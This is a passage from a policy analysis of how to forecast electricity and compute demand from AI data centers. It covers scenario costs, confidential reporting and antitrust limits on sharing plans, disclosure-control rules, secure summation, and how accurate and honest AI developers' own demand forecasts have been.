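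RMI modeled a mid-sized Midwestern utility to estimate the cost of a wrong demand forecast. If the utility planned for high demand and demand turned out low, it would spend about $700 million a year more than if it had forecast correctly, or $101 per household. The cheapest plans for high and low demand both included at least 4,341 MW of solar power and 696 MW of gas plants by 2030, so the utility could start on those without knowing which future it faced. However, RMI measured only the cost of building too much, so its results can't show how much caution is worthwhile.

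Waiting to build is expensive when a shortage would cause large losses. In the example, suppose that being late cost $8 billion per gigawatt because factories left the region or the grid had blackouts. If customers needed 3 GW, starting with 1 GW would cost $18 billion, compared with $6 billion for building everything now. Building in stages also requires equipment that arrives in time. A typical long-distance power line takes more than ten years to complete, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so a utility that waits for firm evidence before starting one may be several years late. Small amounts of battery storage can be added more quickly.

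### The probabilities behind a decision

Critics reply that a decision to build implies a probability, whether or not the planner states it. In the original example, starting with 1 GW saves $4 billion if demand is low and costs an extra $1 billion if it is high. If p is the chance of high demand, the two plans cost the same on average when:

$4 billion × (1 − p) = $1 billion × p

p = 80%

A utility that aims for the lowest average cost and builds all 3 GW now is acting as if high demand were more than 80% likely. If it publishes only the two scenarios, the customers paying for that capacity can't see this assumption, let alone dispute it.

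Limiting the worst waste doesn't require assigning probabilities, as defenders of scenarios can point out, but the result depends on which scenarios are on the list. Leaving one out because it is far-fetched is a judgment about its probability. If a third scenario is added in which customers need 12 GW, the best plan for that case is to build 12 GW now for $24 billion. Starting with 1 GW would cost $29.5 billion, which is $5.5 billion too much, while starting with 3 GW would cost $28.5 billion, which is $4.5 billion too much. Starting with 3 GW then has the smaller worst case, so adding the scenario reverses the decision.

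The same thing happens when planners count scenarios. Stephen Bessasparis, a consultant at the energy firm E3 who wrote the Bulletin article, suggests that a power plant "might be a safe bet" if seven out of nine scenarios call for it. This gives each scenario equal weight. If a planner added six more versions of the low case, the count would become seven out of fifteen, even though the outlook for demand had not changed.

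At least one utility already states probabilities. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes how Georgia Power estimates the probability that each proposed project will choose its territory and its service, along with likely dates and sizes. The utility then simulates the outcome thousands of times and takes the median. The result is only as good as the estimated probabilities, but outsiders can check those later. If only 40% of the projects rated at 70% open, the utility should lower its ratings. EPRI's 2024 range is harder to judge because it has no stated probability, so it can't be clearly wrong, even though EPRI nearly doubled it two years later.

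Koomey's best answer is that such probabilities may be invented. No one has watched AI demand through enough booms and busts to know how often a given forecast comes true, so a figure like 73% would suggest knowledge nobody has. Yet Koomey told the Ohio manufacturers that the usual forecasts are likely to lie at the high end of the range, which is also a judgment about probability. Planners seldom need a precise probability. In the example, the utility makes the same decision whether it thinks high demand is 30% or 70% likely, and needs to debate the number only if it might be above 80%.

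## The case for voluntary and confidential reporting

Companies that order chips and sign cloud contracts have information that would narrow the range of a forecast. The argument for voluntary and confidential reporting is that they will share more of this information if a neutral body asks for it, lets them decline, and publishes only totals. Whether companies must answer is a separate choice from who sees their answers, and the evidence for confidentiality is considerably better than the evidence for making reporting voluntary.

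### What companies could lose

An AI developer's compute plans reveal its strategy. If a rival learned that the developer had reserved a large cluster for March, it could guess when the developer's next model would be ready and hurry its own. A chip seller with the same information could hold out for a higher price.

Past electricity use can also be revealing. Suppose an AI developer had to report that training one model used 12 GWh. A rival could work backward, using round figures for an H100:

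- Computing equipment: 12 GWh ÷ 1.2 (overhead) = 10 GWh
- Chip time: 10 GWh ÷ 1 kW per chip = 10 million hours
- Operations: 10 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,979 trillion per second × 40% of full speed = about 2.8 × 10²⁵

The rival would then know roughly how much compute the model took, which AI developers often keep secret. A site's annual total reveals much less, because it combines training with experiments and serving users. ARI's proposal to report training and inference separately would therefore expose more of an AI developer's confidential information than the annual totals in EIA's pilots.

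Data-center operators also worry about attacks. Details of a site's cooling and backup power would help an attacker shut it down, and one building may house computers for hospitals, banks and the police. This is a good reason to protect equipment details, but a weaker one to hide annual consumption. Guidi and colleagues confirmed hundreds of large sites from satellite images and building maps, so locations are often visible anyway.

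The Data Center Coalition objects to rules that apply to data centers alone. Its Midwest policy director, Brad Tietz, opposes an Illinois bill partly because other industries use a lot of water without the same scrutiny, according to Capitol News Illinois. His colleague Dan Diorio argues that burdensome reporting could also distort the picture of water and energy use, according to E&E News' *States push to end secrecy over data center water use*. A town that sees figures for a data center but none for a nearby factory could misjudge which uses more.

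National totals for a forecast don't create that problem. EIA already requires manufacturers to answer a survey of their energy use, so a data-center survey would have a precedent. Data centers also account for more than half of the growth that US utilities expect in summer peak demand, which is a good reason to ask them more questions.

### A proposal to collect compute plans

Most of these disputes concern buildings and utilities, but in September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed something closer to a survey of compute demand. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The rule would have covered models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s.

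In comments to the department, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group for technology companies, asked for reports once or twice a year, a safer way to submit them than email, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. It also asked for consistent guidance on how to measure compute, which would have made companies' answers easier to add up, but it didn't ask for reporting to be voluntary.

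The department expected about 15 companies to spend an average of 333 hours a year each on the reports, and CCIA thought they would need far more. Even the department's estimate is almost 40 times EIA's estimate for Form EIA-872. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. CCIA's comments still suggest that companies might accept a duty to report compute plans if the government kept the answers secret.

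### How Europe's confidentiality clause came about

In Europe, cloud companies won a guarantee of secrecy. The European Commission's first draft of its detailed reporting rules, from December 2023, already said it would publish the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also wanted to stop people from obtaining a single site's figures through freedom-of-information requests. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that both proposed the same new article, and that the Commission included it almost word for word in its final text of March 2024.

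DigitalEurope warned of "access requests from competitors and NGOs", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*. AlgorithmWatch, which wants the Commission to delete the clause, also cites an estimate that at least $156 billion of US data-center projects were blocked or stalled in 2025. Local opponents would find figures for individual sites useful.

Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency and is taking steps toward it while protecting confidential business information. An EU official said the Commission had analyzed many comments and adopted a text that reflected them. Ten legal scholars warned that the confidentiality clause could violate EU transparency rules. The Commission largely kept the clause in its April 2026 draft of new rules. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap it, according to *MEPs demand Commission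 scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

Commission officials privately feared that operators would stop reporting if each site's data became public, even though the law requires them to report. With that data kept confidential, only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770 sites, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. Nobody knows whether even fewer would have reported without the confidentiality clause.

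### Whether secrecy brings in answers

The Texas audit is better evidence that companies care who sees their answers, because nearly all the developers responded in confidence but hardly any agreed to publication. More may agree before ERCOT publishes the volunteered answers in January. Developers have little to gain from publication when Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers. KEDT reports that ERCOT won't let them choose which answers to release, so a company willing to publish its electricity use but not its water use has to refuse altogether.

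Voluntary reporting has a worse record. In 2018, EIA tested whether it could include data centers in its voluntary survey of commercial buildings. Its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* reports a response rate of 26%, less than half that of the main sample, and interviewers had to make twice as many contacts for each completed case. Many participating data centers skipped the most important questions. Interviewers cited security, the difficulty of finding someone to answer and the survey's voluntary nature as obstacles.

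EIA's promise to keep those answers confidential wasn't enough on its own. The pilot covered existing buildings, and plans are more sensitive, so there is little reason to expect AI developers to volunteer them more readily. The industry is under more political pressure now than in 2018, which could raise the response rate, but there is no evidence yet from EIA's 2026 pilots that it has.

### Sharing plans with rivals

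Competition law also limits what a voluntary scheme can do. If three AI developers told one another how many chips they would buy next year, all three could buy fewer and push the price down. Each could also compete less hard if it saw that its rivals weren't expanding.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. An exchange of information can violate it even if nobody agrees on a price. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), oil companies had shared salary data through a consultant, and the appeals court considered how recent and specific the data were and whether the public could see them. Exchanging private compute plans for next year would look risky on all three counts.

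The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also list exchanges of current or future production capacity as an example of sharing that can be illegal by nature, so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm. The guidelines are less strict about totals from which nobody can easily work out one company's data.

A third party can collect the figures and publish only the total. In 1996, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for such surveys in health care, and companies in other industries used it as a guide. A survey qualified if:

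- a third party managed it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five companies contributed to each published figure, and none made up more than 25% of it;
- readers couldn't identify any company's data.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers had 6.15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with OpenAI holding 28% and Google DeepMind 26%. Because of those shares, the total would have failed the test even if all five had reported. The developers' plans for 2027 would also have failed, because the test requires past data.

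Both agencies have since withdrawn the safety zones. In 2023, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collects data from meat processors, alleging that its reports helped the processors compete less. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* argues that Agri Stats probably operated outside the safety zones, but that companies now have no guidance. The policy group wants the agencies to clarify what a third party may do with individual companies' data and with the totals.

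The agencies also issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000. They withdrew these in December 2024 without replacing them, and asked for comments on new ones by April 24, 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). The FTC gave "information and data sharing" as an example of a subject that might need guidance. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the update.

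AI companies have asked for much broader permission to cooperate. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that call for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another US official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

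Publishing a total doesn't require companies to agree on any limit. But a regulator who suspects AI developers of wanting to slow down together might ask why they need to know one another's combined plans. A private neutral body could ask the Justice Department to review its scheme in advance. A government survey largely avoids this problem because companies report to an agency rather than to one another.

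### The law that protects statistical answers

EIA can offer legal protection that a private body can't. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and reenacted in 2018, applies when a federal agency collects information only for statistical purposes and promises to keep it confidential. EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) concerns the wording of that promise to companies that answer its surveys.

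Under CIPSEA, the agency can't release data that identify a company unless the company consents, even in response to a freedom-of-information request. Regulators can't use a company's answers to fine it or set its electricity rates. An employee or contractor who willfully discloses protected answers commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

A private neutral body would have to rely on contracts to keep companies' data confidential. A company could sue it over a leak, but a court could order the body to hand over its records. Working as EIA's contractor would bring the body under CIPSEA but make it somewhat less independent of the government.

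CIPSEA protects compulsory answers as well as voluntary ones, and some supporters of compulsory reporting accept secrecy on this basis. ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* proposes that a third party anonymize sensitive data before EIA publishes anything. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Trade-Secret Exemptions From Public-Disclosure Laws*, by contrast, calls on Congress to stop officials from treating a project's actual or projected energy use as a trade secret. Public disclosure of this kind would help people who live near a site, but forecasters don't need it.

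Texas also combines compulsory reporting with secrecy. Under its law on large electricity customers, ERCOT can use the data that utilities collect to plan transmission, but the public can't see individual customers' information, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy document. Too much secrecy, however, can keep planners from spotting duplicate requests. One version of the bill from the Texas Legislature (2025) let customers "withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details" when they disclosed similar requests elsewhere. If a customer hides both its name and the other site, a planner can't match the two requests, and the duplicate stays in the forecast.

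### When a total gives a company away

Leaving out names doesn't always hide a company's figure. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to find the other's. With three companies, the risk depends on their sizes. Suppose A, B and C report their planned loads in two regions:

| Region | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 MW | 150 MW | 50 MW | 1,000 MW |
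| South | 400 MW | 350 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |

In the North, B can subtract its own 150 MW from the total and learn that A plans no more than 850 MW, which is 6% above A's actual plan. In the South, the same calculation gives B a limit of 650 MW, which is 63% above A's actual plan. The two totals are equal, but publishing the North's total would reveal much more about A's plans.

Statisticians use this calculation to decide what to withhold. Under the "p-percent rule", they subtract the two largest companies' figures from the total and withhold the total if what is left is less than p% of the largest figure. If the agency sets p at 15%, it withholds the total for the North, where the remainder is 6% of the largest figure (50 ÷ 800), and publishes the total for the South, where it is 63% (250 ÷ 400). Agencies may also use simpler rules, such as requiring at least three companies in every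 total.

Withholding one number is often not enough. If the agency publishes 2,000 MW for the two regions combined and 1,000 MW for the South, anyone can work out the North's figure. The agency therefore has to withhold the South's figure too and publish only the total. It could instead publish ranges, add small random errors, or ask A for permission.

These rules remove local detail where one or two large companies dominate, which is common for AI data centers. A grid planner in the North would lose the demand figure it most needs. The planner might get A's plans directly from the local utility, but a chip maker or investor couldn't.

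A national total for the five largest AI developers would be safer. The three developers other than OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 2.83 million H100-equivalents, or 163% of OpenAI's figure, so the total easily passes the 15% test. But rivals can combine the total with what they already know. Suppose Epoch AI's central estimates are exactly right and a neutral body publishes the total of 6.15 million. Google knows its own figure, and can estimate OpenAI's from disclosed power capacity and SpaceXAI's from company filings. That leaves 2.19 million for Anthropic and Meta together. If Google believes that Meta has at least 0.61 million, Anthropic can have at most 1.58 million. Google learns only a little from this, because the top of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is already 1.72 million.

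Changes in the total over time can reveal more. If the national total of plans falls by 400 MW just after A publicly cancels a campus, rivals can make a good guess at the size of that campus. A neutral body that publishes monthly gives rivals more chances to do this than one that publishes annually.

### Adding up plans that nobody sees

Some AI developers may not want even a neutral body to see their plans. Secure computation lets them calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone. Employers in Boston have used it to measure the pay gap between men and women across the city without revealing their payrolls.

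Suppose three AI developers plan to add 40, 25 and 15 units of compute, where one unit is 100,000 H100-equivalents. All sums keep only their last three digits, as on a counter that returns to 000 after 999.

1. Each developer splits its figure into three numbers. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, and chooses the third so that the sum ends in its real figure. Developer A picks 512 and 731, then adds 797, because the three make 2,040, which ends in 040.
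2. Each keeps one number and sends one to each of the others over a private channel.
3. Each adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the last three digits.
4. Anyone can add the three announced numbers to get the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (40) | 512 | 731 | 797 |
| From B (25) | 308 | 94 | 623 |
| From C (15) | 870 | 466 | 679 |
| Announced sum | 690 | 291 | 99 |

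The announced sums add up to 1,080, so the total is 80, the same as 40 + 25 + 15. B has seen only the number 731 from A, which A would have been just as likely to send if it had planned 400 units instead of 40. The announced sums don't help B separate A's figure from C's.

Developers can still learn about each other's plans from the total. A can subtract its own 40 units and learn that B and C plan 40 together. If A and B share their figures, they can work out that C plans 15. Secure computation therefore removes the need to trust a collector, but it doesn't stop developers from inferring each other's plans when only a few take part. The legal question also remains, because the three developers still learn the total of their future plans.

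The calculation also doesn't check whether the inputs are true. If B enters 50 instead of 25, it still runs and gives a total of 105. In an ordinary survey, a statistician could compare B's answer with its accounts or previous forecasts, but here nobody else sees the answer. Cryptographers can add a test that each figure lies between, say, 0 and 100, but 50 would pass.

The neutral body can't spot double counting of rented chips either, so the three would have to agree beforehand to count only chips they will use themselves.

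Cloud companies could help check past figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that these companies already have billing records and basic data on hardware use, and could probably use them to work out how much compute a customer has consumed. The paper's proposal concerns safety rules, but the same records could show whether an AI developer that reported using 25 units really did. Apart from signed contracts, the records can't show what the developer intends to use next year. Google runs its AI lab on its own chips, so its records would come from the same company whose figures the neutral body wanted to check.

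## Do AI developers know their own future demand?

Collecting AI developers' plans, by law or in confidence, is only worthwhile if they can predict their own needs, and supporters of scenarios doubt that they can. The short record so far suggests that developers have a fair idea of how much compute they will have a year ahead, because they order it that early, but they have been much worse at predicting how much their customers will want.

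### Sincere error and shading

A developer's report can be wrong for two reasons. Sincere error is the difference between what the company expected and what happened. Shading is the difference between what it reported and what it expected. The two add up:

Report − outcome = (report − expectation) + (expectation − outcome)

If a developer expects to need 100,000 chips, reports 130,000 and uses 90,000, its report was 40,000 too high. The developer added 30,000 of that deliberately, and the other 10,000 was an honest forecasting error.

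Sincere errors in a developer's past forecasts should shrink as the date being forecast gets closer, and they shouldn't depend on who asked. Over many years, some forecasts should turn out too high and others too low, unless the developer is always optimistic. Deliberate shading varies with the audience, so a developer might give a utility a high figure and its investors a low one in the same month, or change its figures just before a share sale.

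A run of forecast errors in one direction is weak evidence of dishonesty. Even if honest forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, three in a row will miss on the same side a quarter of the time. A single surprise, such as a boom in AI agents that write code, can also make every developer's forecast too low in the same year.

### Training, research and serving users

Anthropic published the most detailed breakdown so far in the documents for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides this up as follows:

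- Serving paying customers: $2.38 billion (27%)
- Free access to its models: at most $0.64 billion (7%)
- Training, research and internal use: at least $5.93 billion (66%)

Large training runs should be the most predictable part of a developer's compute demand, because the developer decides when to start one and how many chips to use. But Anthropic warned investors that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the company may have to repeat a failed run.

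Researchers usually want to run more experiments than their chips allow, so they use all the compute they get. Forecasting research compute therefore mostly means forecasting the research budget.

The compute needed to serve users is the hardest part to predict. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, and that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Demand also depends on new products. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of the compute for those models long before it released them.

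A developer can hide a bad forecast of customer demand, even from itself, by moving chips between uses. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and plans to use 27 for customers and 73 for everything else. If customers turn out to need 54, it can cut the other work to 46. It still uses 100 units, as planned, although customers needed twice what it expected.

### Plans that proved too low

Few internal compute forecasts have become public, but several of Anthropic's revenue forecasts have. Two come from an October 2025 Reuters report, which Liberal.gr published in Greek as *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026*. The others come from Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* and Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales.

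| Forecast reported | What Anthropic forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $9 billion | About $9 billion |
| October 2025 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $20–26 billion | $30 billion by the end of March 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | Up to $18 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| June 2026 | Revenue from April to June 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |

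Anthropic's forecasts were close a few months ahead but far too low a year ahead. It has also greatly raised its longer-range forecasts. In November 2025, it expected up to $70 billion of revenue in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*. By the following autumn, it expected $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

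These low forecasts look like sincere errors, since a company raising money usually gains from a high forecast, though some companies set low targets in order to beat them. OpenAI also exceeded its 2025 revenue target of $10 billion, bringing in $13.1 billion, according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*.

Revenue is only a rough guide to compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its compute spending grew less than fourfold, partly because the company couldn't get all the compute it wanted.

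Other developers ran short of compute too. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had scaled back its video tool Sora to free compute for its main services. It also reported that users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected, and that the price of Nvidia compute time had risen by about 48% in recent months.

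Anthropic covered part of its compute shortage with short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. It bought $5 billion of compute this way in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Revenue Jumps 1127 Percent Yet Reports Heavy Quarterly Loss*, which covers the company's amended IPO filing of November 2026. That was about half of its compute and infrastructure expenses for the quarter, and Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future. At its usual lead time, it would have booked that quarter's regular capacity between January and September 2025. Its annualized revenue was just over $5 billion in August 2025, and a year later it had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter.

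Not all of the extra cost comes from poor forecasting. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests that temporary discounts on compute from SpaceX had expired.

A developer may also order less than it expects to need, because idle chips are expensive. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 million if booked early and $1.5 million at short notice. If the developer waits, it pays the higher price only if it turns out to need the unit. With p as the chance of needing it, the average costs are equal when:

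$1.5 million × p = $1 million

p = 67%

The developer should book early only the units it is at least 67% likely to need. Its early orders would then be lower than its own median forecast, so a neutral body that treated them as a forecast would underestimate demand. The developer should book more if compute might be unavailable at short notice.

### OpenAI's changing targets

OpenAI has lowered its spending targets and then raised them again. It had cited more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over the coming years, but in February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a 25% increase, to $750 billion. A presentation from the same month gave a figure of about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute.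 July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

Some of these changes may come from different definitions. The first figure had no clear end date. The February figure was for compute, while Stan notes that the $856 billion covers computing power and infrastructure. A forecaster can't calculate OpenAI's error by comparing targets that cover different things.

The figures were also meant for different audiences. OpenAI gave the lower one to investors when many thought its spending was reckless, and it prepared the $856 billion presentation for a computing deal. OpenAI may have shaded the figures to suit each audience, or it may have honestly changed its mind as the business grew. Its internal forecasts from February and July would show which.

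Another widely reported figure was the $100 billion that Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, which was to deploy 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that this became a $30 billion stake. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, Nvidia's chief executive still said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW by 2030, so the smaller investment didn't mean that OpenAI wanted less compute.

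OpenAI's target for 2030 is 30 GW. In April, it had identified just over 8 GW and had possible sources for another 14 GW, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. It had no known source for the remaining 8 GW, more than a quarter of the target.

Chip makers can still expect OpenAI to buy more chips than OpenAI itself expects to buy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that each assumes OpenAI will buy all its chips, according to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026). When OpenAI had essentially one supplier, that supplier could ask how many chips OpenAI needed and plan accordingly. Now there are several, and their forecasts can add up to too much. For example, if OpenAI wanted 4 million chips and three suppliers each planned to sell it 3 million, their forecasts would total 9 million. A neutral body could correct this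 by asking OpenAI how many chips it expects to buy from all suppliers combined, even if the answer were only roughly right.

### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest runs to 2045. Earlier totals of $518 billion and $807 billion used different definitions, so comparing the totals doesn't show how much demand grew.

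The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic, as these examples from Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times show:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | No, except after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
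| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |

The SpaceXAI contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once Anthropic can cancel, it will be committed to paying only about $9 billion at any time, a small fraction of the $120.5 billion. The Amazon contract is much stronger evidence, because Anthropic owes the minimum even if it leaves the chips idle.

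A contract with Amazon binds Anthropic but not its customers. If those customers leave, the data centers may still open on time and use power for research or for someone else's models. A grid planner's forecast could then be right even if an investor's was badly wrong.

The commitments also don't confirm Anthropic's revenue forecast, because the company probably based one on the other. After the first $70 billion, Anthropic owes $377.5 billion over the 39 months to the end of 2030. That comes to about $116 billion a year, or about 60% of the revenue it expects in 2028. Compute and infrastructure cost a similar share of revenue, 58%, in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic seems to have ordered about as much compute as it would need to meet its forecast, so if the forecast is too high, the orders probably are as well.

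Suppliers have also made it easier for Anthropic to sign compute deals. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and Blackstone finance Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic owed $10 billion and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's guarantee lets Anthropic commit to more than lenders might finance on its credit alone, so the size of the deal partly reflects how much Broadcom wants to sell chips.

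Finally, the total is in dollars, and a dollar buys more compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that the amount grows by 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar spent on new chips in 2036 would buy almost 14 times as much compute as in 2026. To convert the $895 billion into an amount of compute, a forecaster would need to know which chips each contract covers and when they arrive.

### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

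In November 2026, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, from about $1.5 trillion to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) says the forecast fell mainly because AI developers had added less new recurring revenue in the third quarter and because investors and lenders had become less willing to finance AI infrastructure, especially without a large cloud company's backing. A delay to 5.8 GW of US data centers was a smaller factor.

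Only the first reason is directly about demand. Tighter financing and construction delays limit how much compute companies can install, whatever their customers want. Part of the cut reflects lower prices. SemiAnalysis lowered Broadcom's expected revenue from custom chips by 11% because cheaper memory had reduced the chips' price, but it left the number of chips unchanged.

The slowdown in revenue growth is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it was short of compute. OpenAI's finance chief said its business grew 70% in the third quarter, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Some customers may have switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. If two developers each expect to need 50 units of compute and customers move 10 units of work from one to the other, both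 forecasts are wrong by 10 units but the total is right. A neutral body that adds up developers' plans can therefore be more accurate than any one developer. Adding them up doesn't help when the whole industry fails to predict the same boom or slump.

### When better algorithms raise demand

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each task, but they also make AI cheaper, so customers may use more of it. Suppose a task comes to need only a quarter as much compute:

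- If customers run twice as many tasks, total compute halves (2 ÷ 4).
- If they run four times as many, it stays the same (4 ÷ 4).
- If they run eight times as many, it doubles (8 ÷ 4).

So far, demand has grown despite much lower prices. The price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Broadband Breakfast reports that Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia told a conference in April 2026 that more efficient models weren't reducing the need for compute, partly because AI agents call a model repeatedly to finish one task.

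But this growth came during a shortage, when efficiency gains let developers serve customers they would otherwise have turned away. For example, a developer with 100 units of compute might be able to run 100 tasks when customers want 150. If efficiency improves by 25%, it runs 125 tasks and still uses all 100 units. If efficiency doubles and customers still want 150 tasks, it needs only 75 units. Total compute could therefore suddenly stop growing once supply catches up, and we can't tell from 2026 whether it will.

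AI developers have an advantage over outsiders in forecasting their own demand, because they know about their efficiency gains before they release a model. Outsiders overestimated the training compute of Claude models partly because they couldn't see such gains. But demand also depends on how much more customers will use at a lower price, which developers don't know.

### A record of dated forecasts

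A neutral body would need developers' dated internal forecasts and the later outcomes to settle how well developers know their own demand. Each forecast should cover fixed periods, such as 6, 12, 24 and 36 months ahead, with separate figures for training, research and serving users. It should also state the expected price of compute. The outcomes should include customers turned away and compute bought at short notice, because a developer can't use more chips than it has, so usage alone can understate demand.

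The body would also need the figures that the developer gave to outsiders at the time. Here are two imaginary developers, in units of compute:

| Developer | Internal forecast | Reported figure | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 130 | 100 |

Outsiders see only the last two columns, where A and B look the same. The first column shows that A was honestly mistaken, while B deliberately skewed its report.

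Companies already prepare forecasts for their boards and lenders, so the body could ask for old ones instead of waiting years to see whether new ones were right. It should ask for every forecast from a given period, since a company that could choose would send its most accurate ones. Anthropic has since gone public, according to cash.ch's *Presse*, so it will regularly publish its revenue and spending, but US securities rules don't require it to publish its internal forecasts.

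The body should then check whether developers' forecasts are more accurate than extrapolating a simple trend. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept tripling each year, it would reach about 17 GW at the end of 2027, while OpenAI's plan is for "low double-digit" gigawatts. The plan will have been the better forecast if OpenAI ends up with 12 GW, but not if it ends up with 17 GW. One result could be luck, so the body would need to compare many forecasts from several developers over several years.

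## Why reports are shaded, and by how much

An AI developer with a good internal forecast may still report a different figure. It usually gains from a high figure when the reader has scarce chips or power to hand out, and from a low one when the reader could block a project or charge for it. Nobody outside the AI developers can yet compare their internal forecasts with what they told others, so the evidence on how much companies shade their reports comes from other industries and from requests for grid power.

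### Different figures for different readers

| Reader | Usual direction | What the company hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Up | A larger share of scarce chips |
| Utility | Up | A place in the queue and room to expand |
| Investor | Usually up | A higher valuation or a larger loan |
| Regulator | Down | Fewer conditions, or a smaller share of the costs |
| Neighbors | Down | Less opposition |
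| Rival | Either | A high figure may discourage the rival from expanding, and a low one hides a coming launch |

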